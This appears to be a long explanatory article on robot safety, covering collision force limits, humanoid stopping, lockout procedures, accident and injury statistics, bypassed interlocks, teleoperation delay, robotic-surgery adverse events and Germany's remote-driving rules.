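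Kirschner and colleagues tested four commercial arms on a device that stands in for a trapped hand. Using the cautious calculation, which assumes an infinite hand mass, they ran the arms at 0.28 to 0.40 metres per second, which should have produced about 280 newtons in each collision. The measured forces ranged from 228 to 427 newtons, and five of the eight were over the limit. The force also depended on where in its workspace the arm hit the device. For a person's back, the same calculation overestimated the force and would have slowed the robots unnecessarily. The researchers concluded that designers should not use the formula for trapped body parts, and proposed charts of measured forces for each robot instead.

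### Disputes about the pain limits

Pain is a questionable measure of safety. Kirschner and colleagues argue that a risk assessment requires knowing how badly a robot could injure someone, and that the point at which pressure starts to hurt does not show this. Older work on robot safety used car-crash injury data on how much energy a body can absorb before lasting damage.

There is still a reasonable case for basing the limit on pain. Pressure from a blunt object generally starts to hurt well before it breaks a bone, so a limit at the onset of pain leaves a margin. People are also unlikely to accept a job in which a machine regularly hurts them, even if it never injures them. And researchers can ethically measure the onset of pain in volunteers, but not how much force breaks their hands.

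Criticism of the study's participants and method is harder to answer. One hundred healthy adults may not represent workers who are older or have arthritis, and certainly do not represent children. The Mainz researchers pressed slowly, but robots usually hit quickly, so the limits for impacts depend on the rule that doubles the force. Zanella and colleagues say the specification described its data as limited and open to revision. They list newer experiments that measured impacts directly or separated the onset of pain from the most pain a person would tolerate. The 2025 edition nevertheless kept the old values.

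Critics have also attacked the physics. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) explains that the specification derives its speed limit from a fully inelastic collision, in which the robot and the body part do not bounce apart. Real collisions usually involve some bounce. Zanella and colleagues reply that this does not matter because the force peaks before any bounce begins, and they reach the same formula without the assumption. This seems right, so the larger weakness is the estimate of the robot's mass. Half the moving mass is a crude figure, because an arm resists a push differently in different positions. For one of the arms that Kirschner and colleagues tested, the specification's rule gave 5.5 kilograms and a detailed model gave 2.9. But when they used the lower figure to set a higher speed, the force on the trapped hand came to 347 and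 413 newtons, so better modelling did not solve the problem.

Measuring is the best protection against a bad prediction, and the 2025 edition now requires it. Kirschner and colleagues estimated that testing three contact points against two body parts takes just over five hours, and a company has to repeat the tests whenever it changes the cell. Hartmann and colleagues expect the requirement to raise engineering costs even for simple jobs, but suggest that simulation could find the worst contact points and reduce the number of tests.

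### How a sharp tool defeats a safe arm

A force that is harmless from a rounded metal casing can drive a screwdriver into someone's hand, because the danger depends on pressure, the force divided by the area it acts on. If an arm pushes with 140 newtons over one square centimetre, the same force through a tip with a tenth of that area produces ten times the pressure. Zanella and colleagues explain that the force limits assume a contact area of no more than about one square centimetre and that, when pressure sets the limit, the permitted speed is proportional to the area. The tip would therefore allow only a tenth of the speed. Even that calculation means little for a blade or a needle, and ISO/TS 15066 advised avoiding sharp contact altogether.

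The arm's own safety functions do not detect the change, so they still limit its speed and force to the values that were safe with a blunt gripper. Gleirscher and colleagues observe that the tool or workpiece is often more dangerous than the robot, and one of their examples is a robot that holds parts for spot welding. Limiting the robot's force does not protect people from welding sparks. This is why the 2025 edition no longer treats any robot as collaborative in itself. According to Zanella and colleagues, only the whole application, including the tool, workpiece and task, can be collaborative.

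Designers can round off edges, enlarge the surfaces that might touch someone, or cover them with something soft. A soft cover acts as a second spring. If it is as easy to compress as the hand, the combined stiffness halves and the permitted speed rises by about 40 per cent, from 1.35 to 1.91 metres per second. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) reports that, for robots with protective skins, predictions were more accurate overall when the formula included the skin's softness. Padding on the arm does not cover the point of the tool, so a sharp tool needs its own guard or has to stay behind a fence.

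Many companies have decided that fencing robots off is simpler than having people share space with them. Gleirscher and colleagues reported in 2020 that manufacturers found too few examples of good practice and were going back to barriers or having people and robots use the space at different times. Hartmann and colleagues think that fast work will often still require separation, by a fence or by monitored distances, because force limits make a robot slow.

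### Warehouse zones and vests

A mobile robot's danger area moves with it. Amazon's best-known warehouse robots are low machines that drive under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a worker at the edge of the floor. The floor is closed to people. If a worker has to go in to pick up a fallen item, staff can mark out an area in the route-planning system, and the robots drive around it.

By 2019 Amazon had also introduced a vest with a transmitter that lets robots detect the wearer from further away, then slow down or change their route. The robots don't have to recognise a person, only receive a signal. But if the vest's battery dies or a worker forgets to wear it, the robots carry on as if nobody were there, whereas a cut wire in a light curtain stops the robot. A designer could fix this by opening the gate only for someone with a working vest and stopping every nearby robot if the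 signal disappears. Without these safeguards, the vest is a useful addition to a closed zone but a poor substitute for one.

Driverless trucks that share aisles with people usually carry laser scanners and stop for anything in their path. The faster the truck moves, the further ahead the scanner has to detect obstacles. A truck that slows by one metre per second every second needs half a metre to stop from 1 metre per second and two metres from 2 metres per second, plus the distance it travels before it starts to brake. A heavy load can lengthen both braking distances. The standard for these trucks is ISO 3691-4, and ISO is drafting a separate one for other industrial mobile robots.

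### When cutting the power makes the robot fall

A two-legged robot has to adjust its joints continuously to keep its balance, so it falls if it loses power, whereas a four-wheeled truck stays upright. When a 60-kilogram humanoid falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules. That is slightly more than the energy of the one-ton cart at Flat Rock if it was rolling at one metre per second. Not all of that energy would go into a person standing beside the robot, but the limit for a hand in the earlier example was half a joule.

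In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the fail-passive gap. They work for Siemens, which makes safety controllers. The team put a small humanoid, a Unitree G1, in a cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres, with a conveyor along most of the edge and a light curtain across the open side. A safety controller monitored the curtain and sent a stop signal over a wireless link. In an ordinary cell, that signal would cut the motor power through a pair of contactors with a known failure rate. Here it went to the robot's own software, which had to make the robot stop walking and stand still.

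Nobody has established how often that software fails, and it runs on a computer without a safety rating. The software has to work, even though it does not have to judge what is harmful. A spring-clamped brake holds without electricity or a program, but a humanoid needs both to stay standing. This also creates a problem for the emergency stop, which has to end with the power off. A red button that leaves a humanoid standing under power does not do what factory workers and rescuers expect.

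Stopping harder does not always help either, because an abrupt halt can knock the robot off balance, as Ding and colleagues explain. A robot with both feet on the ground can stop fairly quickly, but one in mid-step may have to put its foot down first. They measured stopping times of 0.3 to 1.0 seconds, and put the worst total, from the broken beam to standstill, at about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.76 metres in that time, which is more than the width of the cell. That distance does not allow for an outstretched arm or for the robot walking towards the person. The 1.1-second figure also assumes that the wireless link works normally. If the link used the full 192 milliseconds allowed before the system treats it as lost, the total would be nearly 1.3 seconds.

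The researchers cut the communication link in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced stop within 1.3 seconds every time. This is encouraging, but a robot that fell once in every ten attempts could plausibly pass all twelve tests. So the results cannot show that the robot would meet performance level d, the usual requirement for a factory arm.

For now, the dependable way to protect people from a falling humanoid is to keep them further away than it can reach as it falls, including with its arms and anything it is carrying. A robot could also crouch or sit before its power goes off to shorten its fall, but this takes time and working software. A support frame or an overhead tether would work without either, but would limit where the robot can go.

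### ISO 25785-1

No published ISO standard deals specifically with this problem. BSI, the British standards body, says that the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that have to balance, that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and that ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, does not cover industrial settings. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap.

The ISO standard would cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have any number of legs, wheels or arms, so the standard would include four-legged robots and balancing robots on wheels as well as humanoids. It leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls, and machines that people ride or wear. A planned second part will cover how to integrate these robots into a workplace.

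By June 2026 the text was a committee draft, still under review by the responsible committee. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade body, gave the timetable in a February 2026 ZDNet Korea article on the planned humanoid safety standard, *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. ISO approved the project in May 2025, more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, and they hope to publish in about May 2028. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025, which would end at nearly the same time. Novanta says the group wants to specify safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. The German standards body DIN lists a parallel European version.

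The standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It will not cover humanoids in shops or homes, even though people there are less likely to know how far away to stand.

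## Work inside the fence and the accident record

A fence protects people only while they stay outside it, and with every factory robot, someone sometimes has to go inside. When a worker opens the gate, the interlock stops production. But some jobs require the robot to move while the worker is inside, so the worker needs other protection.

### Why people go in

Programmers teach most robots a task by moving the arm through it. In one method, the programmer uses a portable control box called a teach pendant to move the arm to each point and store the position, and the controller later replays the sequence. In another, the programmer leads the arm through the path by hand. OSHA notes that even a program written at a desk generally needs touching up in the cell. The programmer may have to stand within the arm's reach to see whether a gripper closes squarely on a casting.

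People sometimes have to go inside the fence unexpectedly to fix a fault. When a part slips, a sensor gets dirty or a conveyor jams, production stops until someone fixes the problem. People also go in for planned maintenance, such as greasing joints or replacing a cable.

OSHA considers over-familiarity the greatest problem among human errors. People who have watched an arm repeat the same path for months think they know where it will go next, but a robot waiting for a signal looks just like one that is switched off.

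### Slow speed and the enabling device

OSHA recommends that no part of the robot move faster than 250 millimetres per second during teaching. A surprised person may need a second to react, and in that time an arm at this speed moves 25 centimetres. It also has one sixty-fourth of the kinetic energy it would have at 2 metres per second.

A slow robot arm can still crush someone. If a large robot with an effective mass of 200 kilograms traps a hand against a table at 250 millimetres per second, the contact formula for robots that share space with people gives a force of about 970 newtons. That is more than three times the 280 newtons the standard allows for a brief impact. The formula is unreliable for trapped hands, but it is unlikely to be wrong by that much. Slow speed mainly gives people time to get away or stop the robot.

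The programmer stops the robot with the enabling device, a switch built into the pendant. The switch can be released, half pressed or fully pressed, and the motors have power only when it is half pressed. If the programmer faints or drops the pendant, the switch springs open and the robot stops. Someone who is frightened or gets an electric shock may instead clench their hand, which would keep the robot running if the switch were a simple hold-down button. On this switch, clenching presses it fully and cuts the power. The programmer must then let go completely before the robot can move again, because otherwise the switch would pass back through the half-pressed position as the hand relaxed and restart the robot.

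Umbreit (2021), in *Industrierobotik*, a presentation for a German accident insurer, dates the requirement for three-position enabling devices on new installations to 2007. He also warns that pressing the device releases power to the motors, so a waiting movement command may take effect at once. The programmer should therefore also have to hold a separate motion button, so that the robot moves only while one hand keeps the enabling device half pressed and a finger holds the button.

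Some faults appear only at full speed, such as a gripper swinging too wide on a fast turn. Umbreit describes a second manual mode that uses the same two switches but allows up to full speed. This mode removes the extra time to react that slow speed gives, and a programmer who can see well enough from outside the fence has no good reason to use it from inside.

### One person in control

OSHA describes an accident in which a worker was servicing an assembly robot when a colleague tripped the power switch, and the arm struck the worker's hand. To prevent this kind of accident, designers give the robot a single point of control. While the handheld pendant controls the robot, nobody can start it from the main panel or another computer. Every emergency stop must still work, so that anyone who sees trouble can halt the robot.

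The pendant protects the person holding it better than it protects anyone else in the cell. A programmer watching the gripper may not notice a colleague behind the arm. The colleague therefore needs an enabling device too, wired so that the robot moves only while both people hold theirs in the middle position.

Shutting down one robot may also leave its neighbour running, which endangers anyone within reach. In 2021 an engineer at Tesla's factory in Austin, Texas, was programming three robots without realising that only two were off. The third pinned the engineer against a surface and drew blood with its claw, according to a report by The Information summarised in TechSpot's *Tesla factory robot attack on employee highlights company's worker safety issues*. Another worker hit the emergency stop, and the engineer got free and fell down a scrap-metal chute.

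### Lockout step by step

A robot doesn't need power while someone replaces its gearbox. For servicing of this kind, American employers must follow OSHA's binding rule on lockout, which puts the power switch under the control of the people inside the machine. In a robot cell it works roughly like this:

1. The worker identifies every source of energy that could cause movement. Besides the electricity for the motors, there may be compressed air in the gripper, hydraulic pressure, a raised load and a conveyor with its own supply.
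2. The worker tells everyone who uses the cell, then stops it with the normal controls.
3. The worker opens the main electrical switch and closes the air and hydraulic valves.
4. Each person who is going in puts a personal padlock on each switch and valve, with a tag that gives their name, and keeps the key.
5. They release the energy that remains. They let the air out of the lines, prop up or lower the arm, and wait for the electronics to discharge.
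6. They try to start the robot, check with a meter that the voltage has gone, and return the controls to off.

After the job, the workers take out their tools, make sure that nobody is inside, and remove their own locks. If three people went in, the power cannot come back on until all three have come out and removed their locks. Trying to start the robot after locking the switch, before work begins, shows whether they locked the wrong one, which is an easy mistake in a row of identical machines.

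Lockout takes time. If locking out and restarting takes ten minutes and freeing a stuck box takes one, a robot that jams six times a shift loses more than an hour of production. OSHA's rule exempts minor, repetitive adjustments during production if other measures protect the worker effectively. An interlocked gate that reliably holds the robot still may be enough protection for a worker freeing a box, but not for one working underneath an unsupported arm.

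### What people were doing when robots injured them

Early Swedish and Japanese studies, which OSHA cites without giving counts, indicated that many robot accidents happened during programming, maintenance, repair, testing or setup rather than during normal operation. Umbreit similarly reports that more than three-quarters of accidents at German robot installations from 2010 to 2018 happened while people were clearing faults.

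*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) examines 369 accidents in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. Of these, 43 per cent happened during maintenance and 11 per cent during installation or preparation. The other 46 per cent happened while the robot was in operation, but the paper describes the work involved as abnormal jobs, such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot. On that reading, very few of the workers were doing what the designers of the cell had planned for.

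*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) is the best American source on deaths. Layne, who works for NIOSH, the government's institute for research on occupational safety, searched the descriptions in a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each case. He found 41 deaths. In at least 32 of them, the robot was moving under its own power when it hit the person. At least 24 of the 41, or 59 per cent, happened during maintenance, and the true share may be higher because many descriptions were short. Where the description named the maintenance task, it was usually freeing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault.

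Two of the deaths that NIOSH and its state partners investigated happened during simple tasks, and lockout would have prevented both. One worker was on top of a robot at an injection moulding machine, looking for tools, when the machine began its next cycle. The other was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started up again and crushed the worker.

Survivors' injuries differ with the type of robot. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identifies 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 among the severe injuries employers reported to OSHA. Fixed robots caused 54 of them, mainly amputating fingers or breaking bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly breaking legs and feet. The paper recommends guards and collision avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities.

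Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 Korean accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, and want risk assessments to consider operators' personal traits. This is reasonable, but it can divert attention from the machine. In two of the three Korean workplaces they examined in detail, operators wore helmets, goggles and earplugs while loading and unloading parts less than two metres from a robot, with no physical barrier. If one of those operators reached in at the wrong moment, an investigator could call it unsafe behaviour, even though an interlocked gate or a light curtain would have stopped the robot.

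A barrier also has to suit the way people enter. After a robot killed the die-cast operator in 1984, CDC (1985) judged that the barrier had probably been less effective against deliberate than accidental entry. Someone with a job to do inside will look for a way past a low rail or a chain.

### Why nobody can give a clean risk rate

Clearing faults may be far more than several times as dangerous as normal production, but the ratio can't be calculated from these records because none of them includes the hours worked. If fault clearing accounts for 75 per cent of accidents and 5 per cent of the time people spend at robot cells, an hour of it is 57 times as dangerous as an hour of other work there. If it takes up 25 per cent of the time, the ratio is 9.

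The share of accidents that happen during maintenance also depends on how well the fence works, so a high share is partly a sign that fences are effective. A perfect fence would prevent every accident in automatic production, and the accidents inside it would then make up 100 per cent of the total, even if there were only one a year.

Even the number of deaths depends on what counts as a robot. NIOSH researchers had earlier found 61 deaths from 1992 to 2015 in the same census, according to ISHN, a trade magazine. Layne's search covered two more years and found 20 fewer. In 1985 CDC described the die-cast operator's death as the first documented robot fatality in the United States, although Robert Williams had died five years before the operator. The machine that killed Williams was an automatic storage and retrieval system, which OSHA's older chapter on industrial robots excludes.

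Trends are just as hard to establish. Deaths per robot probably fell, since American deaths stayed between seven and nine in each period of five or six years while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. But worldwide installations are a poor guide to the number of robots in American factories, and Layne thinks he missed some deaths. He also found that maintenance appeared in 42 per cent of the cases before 2005 and 73 per cent afterwards. Maintenance may have become a bigger part of the problem, or officials may only have written fuller descriptions.

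The largest set of injury claims comes from Ohio's public insurance scheme for workers. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims and found that the yearly number fell by 51 per cent. They suggest that new safety standards helped, which is plausible, but they lacked the reliable employee counts needed to calculate injury rates. A decline in factory jobs would also reduce claims, and the series ends in 2020, when the pandemic closed many factories for weeks.

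In Germany, robots, automatic machines and transfer lines together caused an average of 283 recorded accidents a year from 2005 to 2012, seven of them severe, out of about 932,000 work accidents of all kinds, according to a fact sheet from Uni Kassel. That is about one in 3,300, but this ratio is a poor measure of the danger to a maintenance technician, since most German workers never go near a robot. It is better to divide accidents by the number of robots in use, as the manufacturer Universal Robots did with German data for 2013 to 2020. Even that doesn't account for differences between robots, since one that runs for a month without a jam exposes people to much less danger than one that jams every hour.

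### Bypassed interlocks

An interlock gives no protection once workers have disabled it, which they do by bridging its contacts with a wire or removing the device. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, studied how often this happens in Germany and why, because no reliable estimates existed. The roughly 1,000 safety experts they consulted thought that at least 37 per cent of stationary industrial machines were affected, permanently or some of the time.

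A newer survey found that the practice was still common. Between 2019 and 2022, the research institute of the German accident insurers questioned 839 people, mostly safety specialists. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports the institute's estimate that people tamper with more than a quarter of all machines, and that this causes about 10,000 injuries a year, some of them fatal. Company managers mostly tolerate the tampering.

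The two surveys establish that bypassing is common enough for designers to expect it, but they don't prove that it declined from 37 per cent to about a quarter. Both rely on experts' estimates rather than inspections. According to DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, the later survey recruited people at trade fairs, at seminars and through social media, so people already worried about bypassing may have been more willing to answer. DGUV has also described the earlier figure as the share of safeguards bypassed on metalworking machines, a narrower category than all stationary machines. Neither figure is specific to robots.

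Workers bypass safeguards to make a job easier or quicker. Sometimes they have little choice. DGUV found that some maintenance was impossible with the protective device in place. A technician might, for example, need to find out why a gripper drops one part in fifty. The fault appears only when the robot is running, but the robot runs only with the gate shut, and the technician can't see the gripper from outside. Bridging the interlock with a piece of wire solves the problem in a minute. If the wire is left there after the repair, the arm will keep moving when the next person opens the gate and walks in.

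*KANBrief* (2012), a German newsletter on safety standards, reported that people also defeated safeguards on newer machines on a large scale, often because the machines offered no safe way to do setup or trace faults. It argued for removing the incentive to do this. For the gripper, that could mean adding a window, a camera, or a slow mode with an enabling device. Designers can also put grease points and adjustment screws outside the fence, and let the robot resume where it stopped instead of repeating the whole cycle. Reducing the number of jams helps most, because it gives people fewer reasons to open the gate.

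The accident insurers' institute publishes a matrix that helps designers and buyers assess the incentive to bypass a machine's safeguards before the machine is used. DGUV notes that European rules now require both manufacturers and operators to prevent such incentives, yet accidents from bypassing keep happening.

Designers can also make bypassing harder. A coded switch closes only when its matching key or tag is present, so a spare magnet won't close it. The controller can raise an alarm if the gate of a robot that jams every day appears to have stayed shut for a week. These measures work best once people can do their jobs with the safeguard in place. Otherwise, a technician who can't bypass the switch may climb the fence.

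### Injuries that a fence doesn't prevent

Robots can also prevent injuries by taking over dangerous work such as lifting heavy objects or cleaning up chemical spills, according to Brookings Institution researchers cited by Fortune (2023). Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), as reported by Suresh and colleagues, found that among workers in Germany, greater exposure to robots led to a 4 per cent decline in the physical intensity of jobs and a 5 per cent decline in disability. Exposure here means the use of robots in a worker's industry, not time spent beside one.

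These improvements are modest, and they are averages across workers. A robot that takes over a welder's job spares the welder from breathing fumes but exposes the technician who maintains it to a new danger. Suresh and colleagues also cite research that found injury rates in developing countries rose in the first years after industries adopted robots, then fell as safety regulation took effect.

Many of the injuries in the Ohio claims happened without a robot hitting anyone. Contact with objects and equipment accounted for 58 per cent of the claims. Overexertion and similar strains, including those from repetitive or forceful movements while loading and unloading parts, accounted for 21 per cent, and falls, slips and trips for 11 per cent. At least 202 of the 1,076 claims involved a robot that had no power at the time, and lockout does not prevent injuries such as a back strain from lifting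 a gripper off an arm.

Strains also cost more than blows, with a median claim of $885 for overexertion and $508 for contact with objects and equipment. Suresh and colleagues classed three-quarters of all the claims as collaborative, but their category includes welding and material handling, which ordinary fenced robots also do. The figure is therefore weak evidence that robots without fences are to blame.

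A fence can keep robots from hitting workers while the pace of work still injures them. In a warehouse where robots carry shelves to workers at the edge of a closed floor, no robot can run anyone over, and nobody has to walk long distances or push a cart. But walking also rested workers' arms and shoulders between items, whereas the robots don't tire and always have the next shelf ready. If a worker used to pick 100 items an hour and now picks 300, an eight-hour shift involves 2,400 reaches instead of 800, many of them to the same few heights.

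Managers set how quickly shelves arrive, and the fence does not limit that pace. Managers can slow it, rotate people between tasks, add breaks, or keep heavy items at waist height. An inspector who checks only the gates and light curtains would pass this warehouse, so injury records need to cover strains at the picking stations as well as collisions on the floor.

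## Direct human control from a distance

In teleoperation, a person continuously commands the robot's movements from a distance, so they can work outside the fence and don't need protection inside it. In the late 1940s, engineers at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago built mechanical arms that let people handle radioactive material from behind a thick wall. Surgeons, bomb-disposal teams and drone pilots now work in much the same way. The robot doesn't have to judge what might cause harm because the person does, but the person has to judge from a picture, and the robot carries out each decision after a slight delay.

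### From hand to tool and back

*Security Landscape for Robotics* (Shah, 2019) describes the da Vinci, a widely used surgical robot with four arms. The surgeon sits at a console with a three-dimensional view of the operation and moves finger controllers, which turn hand movements into instructions for the robot. Robodoc, by contrast, mills bone along a path that the surgical team plans beforehand.

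In a teleoperated system, sensors in the controllers measure the position of the operator's hands many times a second. A computer can filter out tremor and scale the movement down so that, in surgery for example, three centimetres at the console become one centimetre in the patient. The computer sends instructions over a link to the robot's motors, and a camera sends back a picture of the result. Some robots also measure the force on the tool, and motors in the controllers reproduce it so that the operator can feel it.

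The operator can deal with situations that no rule covers. A force limit stops a surgical robot's arm from pressing too hard, but a surgeon is needed to tell a tumour from an artery. A remote driver can see that a police officer is waving traffic through a red light, and a bomb technician can decide to back away and try something else. Speed and force limits built into the robot are still useful because they also apply to the operator's commands.

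Remote operators lose a lot of information by not being there. A single camera gives little sense of depth, so they have to judge distance from shadows and how large things look. Two cameras, one for each eye, restore some of the depth. Without force feedback, surgeons have to watch how far the tissue stretches to judge how hard they are pulling. Similarly, a remote driver can't feel the car start to skid. A surgical camera may show only a few centimetres around the tool, so another part of the instrument can press on an organ outside the picture.

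### Delay

Video takes time to reach the operator because a computer has to compress it and a network has to carry it. The operator's command then takes time to reach the motors. A car at 30 kilometres per hour travels 8.3 metres per second, so a total delay of a quarter of a second adds 2.1 metres to its stopping distance. Without the delay, the car would need about 13 metres to stop, assuming a one-second reaction time and firm braking.

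Delay affects steering more than braking. A remote driver who drifts left turns the wheel right, sees no change, and turns it further. By the time the video shows the effect of the first correction, the driver has already steered too far.

In the 1960s William Ferrell, an engineer at MIT, had people use a remote mechanical hand that responded up to about three seconds late. They soon settled into a pattern of making a short movement, stopping to see the result, and then making the next one. This is called move and wait. It preserves accuracy because the person always acts on a picture of a machine that is standing still, but it is slow. The time for a task is roughly:

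T = T₀ + N × d

T₀ is the time without delay, N is the number of separate movements and d is the delay. A task of ten movements that normally takes 20 seconds takes 50 seconds with a three-second delay. Move and wait also requires the surroundings to stay still during each delay, so it is unsuited to work near pedestrians or on a beating heart.

Delayed force feedback can be worse than none. Suppose an operator tries to push a tool one millimetre into a surface, and the handle pushes back with the force on the tool. Without delay, the hand comes to rest where the two forces balance. With a delay, the hand feels nothing at first and goes the full millimetre. Then the force arrives and pushes it back. How far depends on r, the stiffness of the surface divided by the stiffness of the operator's hand and arm. If the hand settles before each new force arrives, each depth x, in millimetres, determines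 the next:

next x = 1 − r × x

If the surface is half as stiff as the hand, r is 0.5 and the depths are 1, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625, approaching 0.67. If the surface is twice as stiff, the first force pushes the hand back two millimetres, and the tool leaves the surface. The force then stops, so the hand moves forward and the tool strikes again. The tool keeps bouncing until the operator changes grip or lets go. Designers can prevent this by returning only a fraction of the force, which lowers r, or by adding damping. They can also show the force as a bar on the screen instead of applying it to the operator's hand.

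The delay people can tolerate depends on the task. In 2014, Song Xu and colleagues tested medical students on a surgical simulator with delays of up to a second. They considered delays of 200 milliseconds or less ideal and found the exercises very difficult at 800 milliseconds and above. Experienced surgeons might cope better than students, but they have less time to react if a patient starts to bleed. A changing delay is generally harder to work with than a steady one, because the operator can't learn to allow for it.

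### When the link drops

If the link to its operator fails, a robot can carry on as it was, cut its power, or move somewhere safer. Any of these can injure someone, depending on the machine.

| | Holds its position or course | Cuts the power | Moves somewhere safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical arm in a patient | Often the least dangerous, but the patient may move against the instrument | The brakes have to hold the arm, and a gripper may release a blood vessel | Pulling out may tear tissue |
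| Drone | Hovers until the battery runs down, and may drift if it loses satellite positioning | Falls on whoever is below | May hit a crane or building on the way home |
| Car | Drives on with nobody in control | May stop in a traffic lane, where another car can hit it | Has to find a free space and may have to cross other lanes |

Designers therefore have to choose a response for each machine, and often for each stage of a job. A surgical arm might hold still and switch off the current to a cutting instrument. A drone that has just taken off might land, whereas one over a crowd should fly on to an empty area.

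They also have to decide how long a gap in the signal counts as a lost link. If a car at 50 kilometres per hour waits half a second before responding, it travels 7 metres with nobody in control. If it responds after a twentieth of a second, it may brake for every brief interruption in the mobile network, and the driver behind may not expect that.

To move somewhere safer, the robot may have to detect people or vehicles and choose a path around them, so even a teleoperated robot may need to make some decisions without its operator.

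### Injuries and deaths in robotic surgery

The largest body of evidence on teleoperated robots comes from hospitals. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015) analysed 10,624 reports involving surgical robots and their instruments, submitted from 2000 to 2013 to the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions.

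The table shows the main types of technical problem. Some reports count under more than one.

| Problem | Reports | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 |
| Electrical arcing, or damaged covers on instrument tips | 1,111 | 193 | 0 |
| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 | 52 | 2 |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 |
| Video or imaging problems | 275 | 18 | 0 |

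Only some of the 1,078 reports of unintended operation describe uncontrolled movements. Others describe instruments that didn't work or that the system didn't recognise. Burns and broken instruments injured more people than wrong movements did, and a surgeon's judgement can't prevent a worn cable from snapping.

System errors and video problems involved few injuries, but they matter for remote control because they can force a surgeon to stop using the robot. They appeared in 7 per cent of all reports but in 59 per cent of those in which surgeons switched to a non-robotic technique. They also accounted for most restarts and postponed operations. Surgeons could switch because they normally sat a few metres from the patient, with staff at the bedside. A surgeon in another city would need somebody in the operating room who could take over.

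The reports are not a reliable measure of how dangerous the robots were. Manufacturers and distributors, which must report serious injuries and deaths, sent in about 98 per cent of them, and the rest were voluntary. Despite the reporting requirement, Alemzadeh and colleagues warn that the database misses events and contains inconsistencies. A report also does not mean that the robot caused the harm. No more than nine of the deaths appeared in reports of a technical problem, and most death reports gave little or no explanation.

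American surgeons performed more than 1.7 million robotic procedures between 2007 and 2013. Over those years, the rate of reported injuries and deaths stayed at about 83 per 100,000 procedures. Reports of all kinds rose sharply in 2013, but the manufacturer had changed its reporting practices the year before, and press coverage had drawn attention to the problem. Gynaecology, urology and general surgery had 6 deaths per 100,000 procedures, compared with 52 in heart, chest, head and neck surgery, where operations are more complex and surgeons had less practice with robots.

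The study has no comparison group of similar patients who had conventional surgery, so it can't show whether the robots made operations safer or more dangerous. It also describes machines from 2013 and earlier.

### Surgery over long distances

Surgeons have operated across oceans since 2001, when a team in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg. In June 2025 Vipul Patel, a surgeon in Orlando, Florida, removed the prostate of a patient in Angola, about 11,000 kilometres away. A local team stood by in case the connection failed.

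At that distance, some of the delay is unavoidable. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a signal needs at least 55 milliseconds each way, or 110 for the round trip. Real cables don't follow the shortest route, and the cameras, computers and network equipment add more. If the limit is 200 milliseconds, fewer than 90 remain for these extra delays. Between two cities 1,000 kilometres apart, the fibre adds only about 10 milliseconds to the round trip, so long-distance surgery is much easier within a country than between continents.

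Single operations show that remote surgery is possible, but not how often it goes wrong. Even if 100 remote operations in a row went without a lost link, the true rate of lost links could plausibly be as high as 3 per cent. Surgeons also choose the patients and prepare the network carefully for a first attempt. Routine operations at a rural hospital, where remote surgery would help patients most, may have neither a dedicated connection nor a second surgeon.

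### Remote driving in Germany

Germany's ordinance on remotely driven vehicles, *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), turns many of these concerns into detailed legal requirements. It took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires on 30 November 2030. It allows cars, vans, buses and lorries to be driven remotely only in approved areas and at no more than 80 kilometres per hour. The person at the controls is legally the driver.

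The picture delay and the command delay together may not exceed 0.2 seconds unless the operator of the vehicle takes extra precautions. Above that limit, the workstation must warn the driver and show a lower maximum speed. It is the speed at which the vehicle travels no further during the delay than it would have done at the old speed with a delay of 0.2 seconds:

new speed = old speed × 0.2 / delay

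At 30 kilometres per hour, a car travels 1.67 metres in 0.2 seconds. If the delay rises to 0.25 seconds, the driver has to slow to 24 kilometres per hour to travel the same distance during the delay. If the delay stays at 0.25 seconds, the calculation starts again from 24 and gives about 19, so a persistently slow link brings the speed down step by step. The formula is easy to check, but it covers only the distance the vehicle travels during the delay, not how much harder the vehicle is to steer.

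If the connection is lost or an important system fails, the vehicle must detect this by itself and reach what the ordinance calls a minimal-risk condition. It must stop in as safe a place as possible, with the hazard lights on and without endangering other road users. Bundesgesetzblatt specifies that the vehicle may do this with driving functions that would not qualify as automated driving under German law. This makes approval easier, but pulling over safely in traffic is demanding for such functions. The vehicle also needs a separate emergency braking system and, on motorways, a lane-keeping system.

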